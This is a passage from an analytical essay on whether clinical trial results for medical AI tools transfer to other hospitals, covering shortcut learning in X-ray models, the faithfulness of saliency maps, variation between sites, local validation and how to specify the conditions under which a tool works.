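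To find out whether the pneumonia model exploited such clues, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Three of the five show the pattern:

| Pneumonia in the training images | AUC, new patients from the same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
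| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The model scored better at the hospitals it was trained on, and worse elsewhere, when the hospital where an X-ray was taken was a stronger predictor of pneumonia. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the gap between the columns is large.

Still, the fall in AUC from 0.931 to 0.815 overstates how much performance a hospital would lose. The model's AUC was 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 among NIH patients alone, so it did about as well in Indiana as at Mount Sinai and better than at NIH, the two hospitals that supplied its training data. A trial inside one of those hospitals would have found an AUC close to that hospital's own figure, because recognizing the hospital doesn't help the model when every patient is from the same one.

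Similar clues can exist within a hospital, though. Mount Sinai used one manufacturer's portable machines on its wards and another's in its emergency department, where pneumonia was less common (32.8%, compared with 41.1% on the wards). A network could tell the two departments' images apart every time. The researchers learned about the difference in machines only after looking through the images by hand.

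During the pandemic, developers published models that seemed to detect COVID-19 very accurately from chest X-rays. Many developers had trained their models on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so a model could predict the diagnosis from any difference between the sources. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a model and found that it lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. Swapping the left-right markers between positive and negative images shifted its predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent.

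These studies support step 2 by showing that a learned model can depend on features nobody intended. They are weaker evidence about tools that have passed a trial, because the researchers built their models for the studies and never tested them in patient care. The COVID-19 training data were also close to the worst possible.

### Do drugs travel better than models?

The philosopher Alex John London rejects the demand for explanation by comparing AI with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) summarizes his argument that medicine often develops effective treatments before anyone understands why they work, and that the explanations offered in the meantime are often misleading. London concludes that doctors should hold AI to the same standard as other treatments, preferably randomized trials that measure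 outcomes important to patients, and that a model's opacity is not a problem if it passes.

London's comparison also challenges the five-step argument. With "steps in the drug's mechanism" in place of "features", the same reasoning implies that doctors must not apply the results of most drug trials at new hospitals. Anyone who finds that absurd has to reject one of the argument's five steps or explain why AI is different.

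Grote takes the second course. He writes that effects from drug trials "are often claimed to be transferrable" to ordinary care if the trial included all the relevant groups of patients. A model's performance, by contrast, can fall badly even at another hospital in the same city.

Grote words the claim carefully and concedes in a footnote that philosophers dispute how far drug results extrapolate. Drugs do have effect modifiers. Lanabecestat, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, lowered amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, but did not measurably slow their mental decline. *Solving the 'Goldilocks problem' in dementia clinical trials with multimodal AI* (Welchman and Kourtzi, 2025) describes a reanalysis that used a machine-learning model to sort the participants by how fast their disease was likely to progress. Among the slow progressors, about a third of the sample, decline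 was 46% slower with the drug.

If that is right, a clinic with mostly slow progressors should expect a much larger average benefit than the trial found. The evidence is only suggestive, because researchers chose the analysis after the trial had failed, and one of the two authors works for the company Prodromic. But the sorting model was trained on other patients and used only information from before treatment. The example shows that a drug's average effect, like a model's, can depend on the case mix, and that the relevant characteristic may still be unknown when the trial ends.

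Models still differ from drugs because a drug's effect modifiers are mostly in the patients, while a model also depends on the equipment. Manufacturers can change that equipment for every patient at once, as happened with the upgrade in Scotland. Drugs can also vary in manufacture and delivery, but a software upgrade does not change the strength of a pill.

So Grote seems right that hospitals should expect more trouble transporting AI results than drug results, although he gives no count of how often each kind fails. AI therefore needs better evidence of stability than a typical drug does, but that evidence need not be a list of features. In Grote's own example, the eye-disease program in Thailand, a few test photographs in each clinic would have been enough. He does not endorse step 3 either. He thinks transparency is strictly speaking neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work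 well in new places, though opacity makes it harder for auditors to find out whether it will.

### Explaining an output and validating a model

The dispute about opacity often concerns a different decision, namely whether a clinician may act on a model's output for a particular patient. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) compares two answers. According to the *Explanation View*, the clinician must have an explanation of why the model produced this output. According to the *Validation View*, the model need only have met the safety and reliability standards that apply to drugs and devices.

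Holm defends the Explanation View for decisions that doctors and patients make together. In an example he takes from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque model recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her that the model is usually right but not why it recommends this operation over the alternatives, so she cannot weigh the reasons against what matters to her. Holm accepts that validation alone may sometimes justify relying on a model for other decisions.

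Holm's argument is persuasive for the woman in his example, because even a well-supported average effect would not tell her why she should have surgery. But it does not weaken the five-step argument. A clinic deciding whether to adopt the MASAI procedure wants to know its average effect on thousands of women, and an explanation of one woman's score would not supply that. The need for an explanation is also smaller in MASAI, because a radiologist looks at the mammogram and can tell the woman what looked suspicious.

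The Validation View bears on transport, but Holm does not specify where the validation has to take place. A model that passed every test in Malmö would satisfy the view, but an American clinic could still doubt that the result applied at its own site. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues, whom Holm quotes, avoid this problem by asking for validation in as many diverse populations as possible.

Juan Durán has developed a broader alternative to looking inside the model, called *computational reliabilism*. In its latest form, which Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, sets out, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable system produced it. A reliable system is one that would usually give correct outputs over an appropriate range of cases. People establish this with *reliability indicators*, which Durán sorts into three types:

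- technical performance, including error rates, tests on unfamiliar data and the record of similar methods
- the scientific knowledge and expertise that went into the system
- scrutiny by the wider scientific community, such as attempts to replicate results

Durán warns mainly about a network that classified people as criminals or non-criminals from identity photographs, with an AUC of about 0.95. Its developers knew that it used facial traits such as the distance between the eyes. He argues that neither the accuracy nor knowing which traits it used justified believing that anyone was a criminal, since no accepted theory of crime connects those traits to criminality. He concedes in a note that a defender of transparency could reply that the list of traits is what exposes the problem. That reply seems right, and it suggests that a list of features is often more useful for rejecting a model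 than for trusting one.

On Durán's account, step 3 is false, because a system can be reliable whether or not anyone has traced how it computes its outputs. But the phrase "an appropriate range of cases" brings the question of transport back. He says that a system may be only "locally reliable", and his example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. It succeeded commercially in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark used it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. (Disagreement with local doctors does not prove that the program was wrong.)

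A hospital would therefore have to show that its patients and machines fall within the range where the system is reliable. It could use Durán's indicators to decide where to look for evidence, but he admits that they can conflict, change over time and differ in importance from case to case. He gives no rule for deciding when a hospital has enough evidence.

### Two gaps in the argument

Step 1 is too strict in requiring a hospital to have reason to believe that no uncorrected difference changes the effect, because a hospital can also learn what to expect from a sample of sites. Suppose researchers pick 30 hospitals at random from one country, run a large trial in each, and find that a tool adds between 1 and 3 detected cancers per 1,000 women at nearly all of them. Another hospital in that country can expect a result in the same range. It has good reason to think that differences between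 hospitals change the effect, and it may not know which ones, but the range already includes their influence.

Step 1 is also too strict about the size of differences. A hospital can tolerate differences that are too small to change its decision, and it can sometimes bound the effect of a difference it does not understand, as with the scanner that was not in the trial. A more reasonable version would require reason to believe that the uncorrected differences are too small to change the decision, or that the forecast already allows for them. A trial in one place, such as MASAI, does not provide that reason by itself, so this weaker version of step 1 still applies to such trials.

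The move to step 3 is a more serious mistake. A hospital needs reason to believe that none of the model's features has changed in a harmful way, but it can have that reason without knowing what the features are. When researchers ran the same prostate slides through three scanners, the cancer grades hardly changed. That result covers every feature the models used, including any that nobody has thought of, because if the scanners had altered a feature enough to matter, the grades would have changed too.

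The same kind of test would distinguish the two models in the thought experiment. If the hospital ran both on stored images of patients who turned out to have the disease, model A would flag 84% of them and model B 16%. The hospital could notice this difference and fix model B without knowing about the halo. Halving every score leaves the patients in the same order, so lowering B's threshold from 2 to 1 would restore both its sensitivity and its false positive rate. Comparative process tracing supports this approach, because the features affect patients only through the score and the marks that the radiologist sees, and a hospital can compare those directly.

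The prostate and halo tests work because they cover the change in question, but they are weaker evidence about changes nobody has tried. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex in X-rays from both data sources. A model that used sex to guess who had COVID-19 could therefore pass a test at a second hospital if the same share of infected patients there were men, and fail when that share changed. They conclude that testing on outside data is not enough and that developers should also use explanation methods before any model reaches patients.

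A feature can also be stable across hospitals and still make the model useless. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often show one. Zech and colleagues point out that a model might learn to detect the drain. It could then be accurate at many hospitals but miss undiagnosed patients, who need it most. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found that performance on two public collections of chest X-rays dropped when images with drains were left out.

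Knowing the feature would expose that problem immediately, which is a good reason to look for features. But testing the model only on patients without drains would also expose it, as would a trial that counted how many undiagnosed patients got treatment sooner. The case is a reason not to rely on accuracy figures alone, and a hospital can supplement them in any of these ways.

### What would count as knowing the features?

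Step 4 says that nobody knows the features of an opaque model. If "opaque" means complete ignorance, that is true by definition, but few models are opaque to that degree. How much anyone knows also depends on what a feature is. There are at least three candidates:

| Kind of feature | Example | What people know | Use to a new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | The brightness of one point in an X-ray | All of them | Very little, since any new scanner changes most of them |
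| Nameable concepts | A left-right marker, the ragged edge of a tumor | Some of them | Staff can check whether their own images differ in this respect |
| Internal representations | The 1,024 numbers that one common network computes just before its output | Their values, but rarely their meaning | Engineers can compare their distribution at the two sites |

If features are pixels, developers know them all and step 4 is false. The pneumonia networks took in images of 224 by 224 pixels, so a complete list has 50,176 entries and is not useful. If features are internal representations, developers can print out every value. They can also notice that the values at a new hospital look different, as Roschewitz and colleagues did with their image summaries, without knowing what any single value represents.

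Step 4 is plausible only for nameable concepts, and even there people can have partial knowledge. Researchers established one feature that the COVID-19 model depends on by swapping the left-right markers. Grote describes how Nenad Tomašev and colleagues examined a model that predicts sudden kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. They removed the influence of individual variables to see how the predictions changed, and checked whether the model could also predict known signs of the disease. Grote considers this a useful check, but thinks the model has far too many inputs for the check to guarantee stable performance.

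Developers can also build models that are easier to understand from the start. Grote favors this approach, and his main example is a network by Alina Barnett and colleagues that examines mammograms by imitating how radiologists compare a new case with earlier ones. Such a network still uses deep learning, so its users would know more about its features but not everything.

For anyone who accepts step 3, partial knowledge of the features is of limited use, because finding one unwanted feature does not show that there are no others, and a model may depend on patterns that doctors have no word for. But the hospital only needs to know how the model's output responds to the differences between its own site and the trial, which does not require a complete list of features. Identifying a feature is valuable when it helps predict that response, as the left-right marker does for a hospital that uses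 a different style of marker.

### Do explanation methods find the real features?

The most common way to look for the features an image model depends on is a *saliency map*, which is meant to highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output. When the map highlights a tumor, people tend to conclude that the model used the tumor, which is safe only if the map is *faithful*, meaning that it shows what the model actually used.

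Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. Take a tiny model with two inputs:

*f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂*

If a model adds its two inputs after multiplying them by learned weights of 3 and 1, an explanation based on how strongly the output reacts to each input would be (3, 1). If random weights, say −1 and 2, replace the learned ones, the explanation should change to (−1, 2). A method that still gives (3, 1) cannot be describing what the model learned. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" applied this test to real networks by randomizing the weights one layer at a time or all together and comparing the maps before and after. In a second check, it trained a network on the original images with shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a properly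 trained network.

Some popular methods do not show which features a model depends on. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, reports that the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM do not depend on the model's weights or its training data. Such a map can look convincing because it traces the outlines of objects in the picture, such as a lung, much as an edge-detection program would, but a doctor would learn nothing about the model from it.

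*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight saliency methods and found that the ones that leave the network's gradients unmodified did respond to randomized weights. (Gradients measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly.) The 2018 result is therefore not a good reason to dismiss all saliency maps.

Saliency methods performed poorly on medical images. Arun, Li, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested how well eight methods located abnormalities, whether their maps changed when the model's weights were randomized, and whether they gave consistent results. Every method failed at least one test. Five failed the randomization test on one dataset, but only two failed it on the other, so a method's faithfulness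 on one task is weak evidence that it will be faithful on another. Arun and colleagues recommend locating abnormalities with a model trained to do so.

Newer work often builds the explanation into the model. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier, HiT, whose saliency maps are part of how it works. When the researchers randomized its weights, the new maps bore little resemblance to the originals, so HiT passed. HiT classifies ordinary photographs, so this result does not show that a medical version would work as well. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* describes several recent attempts to change what chest X-ray models learn, including one that trains the model on records of where radiologists look.

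A saliency map should at least pass the randomization test, but a map can change whenever the weights change and still highlight features the model doesn't use. Changing the input and observing the model's output gives stronger evidence, so swapping the left-right markers was more informative than the saliency maps that had drawn attention to them.

Even a perfectly faithful map shows where a model's evidence lies but not what that evidence is. Holm calls this the *interpretability gap* and notes that clinicians tend to fill it by assuming that the model relied on whatever they would have noticed. In the halo example, the halo surrounds the suspicious spot, so the maps for models A and B would highlight nearly the same area. A radiologist comparing them would probably conclude, wrongly, that both models rely on the lesion, and would expect both to work at the new hospital.

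For data in tables, such as blood tests, other methods list the variables behind a prediction. One method, LIME, fits a simple formula that imitates the model for cases similar to the patient's. In Grote's hypothetical example, LIME attributes a high risk of kidney failure 25% to age, 20% to blood pressure and 15% to creatinine. These lists are easier to read than a colored image, but Grote notes that researchers have found reliability problems with them too.

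### When everyone knows the features

Suppose a hospital avoids all of these difficulties by using a formula that fits on one line. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work badly. An invented score for kidney risk might be

*score = age ÷ 20 + 2 × creatinine*

with creatinine in milligrams per deciliter and an alert for every patient who scores 6 or more. Nothing about this model is opaque. Its users know both of its features and how much each one counts.

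Suppose also that a trial has shown that the alerts help patients. The hospital's laboratory then switches to an *assay* (a method of measurement) that reads creatinine 0.2 lower, and nobody tells the people who run the alerts. A 70-year-old whose creatinine would have read 1.4 now gets a result of 1.2, so the score falls from 6.3 to 5.9 and no alert goes off. Patients who would have scored just above the threshold lose the benefit that the trial measured, although the formula, the patients and the doctors have not changed.

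Knowing the features is therefore not enough to transport a trial result. The hospital also has to know how each feature gets its value locally, which the formula doesn't show. In the study of Israeli births, a real model failed in a similar way because of a measurement familiar to every midwife. A list of features also doesn't show whether nurses respond to an alert or whether doctors already give good care without one.

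The list would still save time. Someone who knew that the score used creatinine would know to ask the laboratory about its assay and could then correct the error by adding 0.2 to every result. Named inputs probably helped the researchers in Israel in the same way. With an opaque model, staff might have to compare hundreds of inputs or search through technical records, as the researchers in Scotland did.

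But a hospital could detect the effect of a new assay without seeing the model's formula. It could measure the same blood samples with the old and new assays, run both sets through the model, and count how many patients no longer get an alert.

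## Evidence that does not depend on knowing the features

Running the same blood samples through two assays shows how a change of equipment affects an AI tool, even if nobody knows how the tool works. A hospital can also find out how much the tool's results have varied among other hospitals, measure the tool's accuracy on its own patients, or compare its conditions with those under which the developer has shown the tool works. Each method rests on an assumption, and the hospital needs to know when that assumption is likely to fail.

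### How much do hospitals differ?

Suppose ten hospitals each run a large trial of an AI tool for mammography. On average, the tool finds 2.0 extra cancers per 1,000 women. The standard error of that average, which measures how far chance is likely to have moved it, is 0.3. The effect also varies from hospital to hospital, with a standard deviation of 1.0. (These numbers are invented.)

The 95% confidence interval for the average effect is

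2.0 ± 1.96 × 0.3, or 1.4 to 2.6.

A hospital outside the trial might expect its own effect to lie in this range, but the range describes the average across hospitals. For a single new hospital, the relevant range is the *prediction interval*, which includes the variation between hospitals:

2.0 ± 2.3 × √(0.3² + 1.0²), or about −0.4 to 4.4.

The multiplier is 2.3 instead of 1.96 because ten hospitals give only a rough idea of how much hospitals vary.

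The prediction interval includes zero, so the tool might not help at the new hospital. But if effects follow a bell curve, there is about a 95% chance that it will find at least some extra cancers there.

Adding hospitals would hardly narrow the prediction interval. With a thousand hospitals, researchers would know the average almost exactly, but the interval would still run from about 0 to 4. To narrow it further, they would have to find out why hospitals differ. If the number of readers explained three-quarters of the variance between hospitals, the interval for hospitals with the same number of readers would be half as wide.

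The interval is reliable only if the new hospital is like a random draw from the group researchers studied. Hospitals that volunteer for trials may have more staff or newer machines than those that don't. If all ten hospitals used the same scanner, there would again be no overlap with a hospital that uses a different one.

### A model that worked at 45 hospitals

S-PATH, a model that predicts a surgical patient's risk of needing a transfusion, is one of the few clinical models tested on this scale. Before an operation, staff can order a *type and screen*, a blood test that lets them find matching blood quickly. Many hospitals decide who needs one from a chart of how often each kind of operation has required a transfusion. S-PATH also uses the patient's age, blood counts and illnesses. *Multicenter Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Surgical Transfusion Risk* (Lou, Kumar and colleagues,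 2025) compared the two approaches using records of about 3.3 million operations at 45 US hospitals.

S-PATH had a median AUC of 0.929, compared with 0.857 for the chart. With both set to catch 96% of patients who needed blood, S-PATH recommended the test for 32.5% of patients at the median hospital, while the chart recommended it for 51.6%. The median reduction was 17.9 percentage points, and half the hospitals had a reduction between 14.8 and 24.9 points.

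That is good evidence for a similar American hospital, but the model relied more on local data than "no retraining" suggests. One of its 20 inputs was the hospital's own past transfusion rate for each kind of operation, which required at least 50 earlier cases. The thresholds also seem to have been set locally, because sensitivity was almost identical across hospitals (95.8% to 96.0% for the middle half). A hospital adopting S-PATH would have to set its threshold using data from past patients, and might miss the 96% sensitivity target with new ones.

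Performance also varied more at hospitals that did fewer operations. The complexity of the patients and operations did not account for the variation. Lou and colleagues could not explain it, even though all of the model's inputs have names and the most influential ones, such as the share of red cells in the blood, make sense to doctors. The researchers still recommend local validation, especially at small hospitals, and note that large academic centers were overrepresented and that most of the community hospitals were in Michigan.

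### Models that failed in the next trial

Results in psychiatry are less encouraging. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues used data from five international trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia to train models to predict which of 1,513 patients would be in remission after four weeks. They measured *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and would be 50% for guessing.

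| Patients used to test the model | Mean balanced accuracy | Tests better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| The same patients it was trained on | 72% | 5 of 5 |
| Other patients in the same trial | 60% | 3 of 5 |
| Patients in a different trial | 54% | 3 of 20 |
| A fifth trial, after training on the other four | 54% | 2 of 5 |

These models failed even though they were transparent regression formulas that gave a weight to each of up to 217 known predictors.

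The trials recruited from 194 sites on four continents, so a large number of sites does not guarantee that a model will work elsewhere. Sites in one trial share a protocol, a way of recruiting patients and often a drug. Chekroud and colleagues point out that a model trained inside one trial cannot learn the influence of anything that is the same for all the trial's patients. If the ten mammography hospitals also shared a protocol, the variation among them would understate how much an ordinary hospital might differ.

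The fall from 72% to 54% overstates the failure, because the 72% came from testing models on their own training data. The realistic starting point was 60%, so the models had little predictive power even before they were moved. Later models did better. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* describes models trained on 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 with a first episode of psychosis. Their balanced accuracy for remission was 62–69% within each group and 64–66% when each model was applied to the other group. Two groups are too few to estimate a prediction interval, but the result shows that models in this field do not always fail when moved.

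### The same patient on two machines

A hospital with a new scanner can answer the narrower question of whether the scanner changes the tool's output by comparing scores for the same patients on the old and new machines. Suppose 50 healthy women have images from both, and the new scanner raises their scores by 0.5 on average. If the increase has a standard deviation of 0.4 across the women, the 95% confidence interval for the average increase is about 0.4 to 0.6. Comparing separate groups of women on each machine would take 625 women per group for the same precision, assuming the spread of scores from the earlier worked example.

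The test needs no diagnoses, but it can miss changes that affect only cancers. A group of 50 women from routine screening will probably include no cancers at all. The test would then miss a fault in the new scanner that blurs small tumors and leaves everything else unchanged. The prostate researchers avoided this problem because they could rescan slides of known cancers.

When a scanning method does not use X-rays, the same people can be scanned on many machines. In a 2019 study by Ayumu Yamashita and colleagues, nine healthy volunteers had brain scans at 12 MRI sites. Because every site scanned the same volunteers, the researchers could separate differences between machines from differences between the people each site usually scans. Both kinds of difference affected measurements of brain connectivity at least as much as psychiatric disorders did. A model that diagnosed such disorders from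 these measurements could easily report an illness when only the scanner had changed.

Where repeated scans of people would be harmful, researchers can use a *phantom*, an object made to resemble tissue. In a 2015 study, Dennis Mackin and colleagues scanned one phantom on 17 CT scanners and calculated texture measurements of the kind that some cancer models use. Some measurements varied about as much between scanners as they did between the lung tumors of 20 patients. The same phantom can go to every hospital, but the way a network trained on patients responds to a block of rubber or cork may be a poor guide to how it will respond to a breast.

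Researchers can also test a network by altering the image. Surgeons often mark suspicious moles with purple ink, so in 2019 Julia Winkler and colleagues tested a commercial network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, on images with and without the ink. The network wrongly flagged 17 of 107 harmless moles without ink and 58 with it. A clinic that marks moles before photographing them would therefore get far more false alarms than one that marks them afterwards.

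Altering images requires some knowledge of the features, since someone had to suspect that ink might matter before anyone could test it. Comparing two scanners requires no such guess, but the result applies only to those two machines at the settings in use that day. In Scotland, a test before the software upgrade would not have predicted what happened after it.

### Local validation instead of external validation

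Developers usually do *external validation* by testing a model on one or a few datasets from outside the hospitals that supplied its training data. *All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) argues that hospitals should stop treating this as the decisive test. Developers tend to choose whichever outside datasets are available, so the patients may not resemble those of the next hospital that buys the model. Nobody has a validated measure of similarity between populations that a hospital could use to find a closer match. Even hospitals with similar patients can differ in equipment and routines.

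They propose *recurring local validation*:

1. The hospital runs the model on its past records.
2. It then runs the model in *silent mode*, in which the model scores new patients but clinicians do not see the scores, and compares the scores with the patients' eventual diagnoses.
3. If necessary, engineers adjust the model with the data collected in silent mode.
4. The hospital repeats the check regularly, because patients and equipment change.

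A published version, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, adds that a readmission model should arouse suspicion if it works equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because care differs so much between those cities.

Hospitals need evidence from elsewhere, even though the case for checking locally is strong. Results from many other hospitals show how large a problem to expect, and a small hospital may have too few patients to measure a tool's performance precisely. With S-PATH, the hospitals with the fewest patients had the most reason to check, because its performance varied most there.

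### New threshold or new training?

*Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings* (Yang, Soltan and Clifton, 2022) compared ways of using local data at four hospital groups, or *trusts*, in England's National Health Service (NHS). The researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 from emergency patients' blood tests and vital signs. They then applied each network at the other trusts unchanged, with a threshold reset on local patients, or with some retraining on local patients. They aimed for a sensitivity of 85%. The table shows the average result at each trust.

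| Trust | COVID-19 cases in the test | Sensitivity, unchanged | Sensitivity, new threshold | Sensitivity, retrained | AUC before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 2,012 | 76% | 80% | 81% | 0.866, 0.873 |
| Portsmouth | 384 | 67% | 79% | 80% | 0.869, 0.889 |
| Birmingham | 91 | 71% | 88% | 86% | 0.860, 0.870 |
| Bedfordshire | 29 | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.915, 0.925 |

Most of the improvement in sensitivity came from resetting the threshold, which requires no access to the model's internals. A lower threshold also causes more false alarms. Retraining raised the AUC by only 0.007 to 0.020. A new threshold was nearly always enough to get the gain in sensitivity, although Yang and colleagues conclude that local customization is crucial.

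The researchers partly adapted even the "unchanged" networks to the new trust by using its own patients' data to rescale each blood test and vital sign to an average of zero. This would correct for a laboratory whose assay reads low, but it would also hide a real difference if one trust's patients were sicker.

The Bedfordshire results are too imprecise to show which method worked best. With 29 cases, a sensitivity of 86% is uncertain by about plus or minus 13 percentage points. At Oxford, the researchers set the threshold using patients from before the pandemic and from its first wave, then tested it on the second wave. Sensitivity missed the 85% target by about five points, which illustrates why one check may not be enough. But at Portsmouth it missed by about six points without such a gap in time, so the gap may not explain the miss at Oxford.

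### The cost of counting cancers

Local validation is much slower for a rare disease. If 6 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, a clinic must screen about 16,700 women to collect 100 cancers. Suppose the tool flags 80 of them. The standard error of its sensitivity is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 88%. After all that screening, the clinic knows the sensitivity only to within 8 percentage points. Halving the uncertainty would take four times as many women, or about 67,000.

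Recurring checks are even harder. A clinic that screens 10,000 women a year will have about 60 cancers among them, enough to measure sensitivity to within 10 percentage points. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 75%, it would need about 530 cancers, or nearly nine years of screening.

Stored mammograms can shorten the wait, but only if they were taken with the machines and software the clinic uses now. The clinic also needs to include interval cancers, which doctors may not diagnose until a year or two after the mammogram. If it counts only the cancers its own readers found, it leaves out those the tool could help with most.

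False alarms are much easier to check. With 1,000 healthy women, a clinic can measure a specificity of 95% to within about 1.4 points. Local validation can therefore reveal a sudden rise in false alarms within weeks, as it could have in Scotland, while a loss of sensitivity may go unnoticed for years. Several clinics with the same machines and software could pool their cancer cases to detect such a loss sooner.

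### Do local data make the trial redundant?

The extrapolator's circle is the worry that enough local evidence would make the original trial unnecessary. A large randomized trial at the hospital would replace it, but local accuracy data cannot, because an accurate tool may still not benefit patients.

Suppose the clinic's readers found 75 of the same 100 cancers without AI, and the tool flags 80. Those 80 could include all 75 that the readers found and only 5 that they missed, or all 25 that they missed and 55 that they found. The tool's sensitivity is 80% either way, but it could help the readers find 5 more cancers in the first case and 25 more in the second.

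The clinic can find the true figure by checking which of the missed cancers the tool flags on stored images. It still has to predict how often its readers will accept a flag on something they had dismissed. If they accept 60% of such flags, the gain falls to between 3 and 15 cancers. The readers may also become less careful because they expect the tool to help.

A trial measures how doctors respond to the tool, at least for the doctors who took part, and can follow patients long enough to count interval cancers. Local images show how much the tool could add, and the trial provides evidence about how much of that potential doctors turn into benefit.

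Youssef and colleagues say that local validation can assess clinical usefulness and fairness as well as accuracy. The silent mode they recommend cannot establish usefulness, because clinicians don't see the scores and so can't act on them. A later stage in which clinicians use the tool could establish it, but the hospital would need a comparison group to know what would have happened without the tool.

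### Can a hospital skip the diagnoses?

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that estimating accuracy at a new site from images and scores alone requires an assumption about how that site differs from the old one. Such estimates are convenient because collecting diagnoses is the slow part of measuring accuracy.

Consider an invented tool that flags 17% of patients at the trial site. One patient in ten there has the disease, and the tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. At a new hospital it flags 31%. At least three explanations fit that number:

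| Explanation for the rise to 31% | Patients with the disease | Flags that are right | Patients classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disease is more common, but looks the same | 30% | 77% | 87% |
| More patients have suspicious images, and each image carries the same risk as before | 16% | 47% | 82% |
| A new scanner makes more healthy patients look ill | 10% | 26% | 75% |

As in the earlier scanner example, the hospital cannot tell from the flagged share alone which explanation is right. Garg and colleagues show that even perfect knowledge of all the new images, together with all the images and diagnoses from the old site, is not enough in general to calculate a model's accuracy at the new hospital. The accuracy of an arbitrary model can be calculated if and only if the hospital's assumptions and data leave just one possible value for the probability of disease given each image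 at the new hospital, which they write as *p_t(y | x)*.

The first two rows correspond to assumptions that do this. In *label shift*, the disease becomes more or less common but produces the same images. In *covariate shift*, the mix of images changes but a given image indicates the same probability of disease. Garg and colleagues prove that a method that is right under one assumption is wrong under the other, even when the images are identical. Score alignment, which corrects scores without local diagnoses, also depends on an assumption, that prevalence stays roughly the same.

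This limit applies to transparent models as much as to opaque ones. The proof assumes that the hospital has the model, which could be a formula that fits on one line. Even if the hospital knew every feature, it could not work out from them how many of its flagged patients are ill.

Estimates of a model's accuracy can be useful even without diagnoses from the new site. Garg and colleagues propose a method called *average thresholded confidence*. If a model is wrong about 11% of cases at the old site, they find the confidence level that 11% of those cases fall below. If 15% of cases at the new site fall below the same level, they estimate that the model is wrong about 15% of cases there. On standard collections of images and text, the method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. The researchers concede that it must fail for some kinds of change. It is likely to fail when a model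 is just as confident as before but wrong more often, so a hospital would do better to use the estimate as a warning of problems than as proof that the model still works well.

### Saying where a tool works

Developers could make a hospital's task easier by specifying the conditions under which their tool works. Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, build a theory around this idea. They start from London's comparison between AI and drugs, and from his work with Jonathan Kimmelman on how researchers develop treatments. A molecule works as a treatment only at a certain dose, on a certain schedule and in certain patients, and much of drug research consists of finding those conditions. Kimmelman and London call the molecule and these conditions together an *intervention ensemble*.

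Ratti and Zuchowski propose an equivalent for AI, the *learning ensemble*. It is a set of conditions, each with boundaries, within which a system reliably does what its developers intend. They divide the information in it into three dimensions:

- the boundaries of reliability, including who uses the system, on what equipment and with what data
- performance, including which measures the developers chose and why
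- function, meaning both what the system outputs and what that output is supposed to achieve

A system has *ensemble-reliability* if it works under the stated conditions. *Use-reliability* concerns whether it works in new places. A hospital can infer that the system will work there if its own conditions fall within the stated ones. For the MASAI trial, the stated conditions would include Transpara version 1.7, GE's Senographe Pristina machines, experienced Swedish readers and a second reader for the highest scores. An American clinic that uses tomosynthesis and single reading could tell from this list that it was outside the tested conditions.

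Nobody needs to know the features to write such a list, but it has to include every condition that matters, which is the same difficulty as with support factors. Its categories also have to be narrow enough, and "Hologic machines" would have been too broad for Mia in Scotland.

Another problem is finding where the boundaries lie. Drug researchers try several doses, including some that turn out to be too low or too high. MASAI tested one type of machine at one screening unit, which shows that the procedure worked under those conditions but not how far a hospital can depart from them. To find a boundary, a developer has to test the tool on both sides of it. Ratti and Zuchowski give examples of what belongs in an ensemble, not a complete list, so their proposal is best seen as a format for reporting such tests.

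### Repeating the trial in Britain and the United States

The most direct way to depend less on a single trial is to run another one somewhere else. Two large mammography trials of this kind are now under way.

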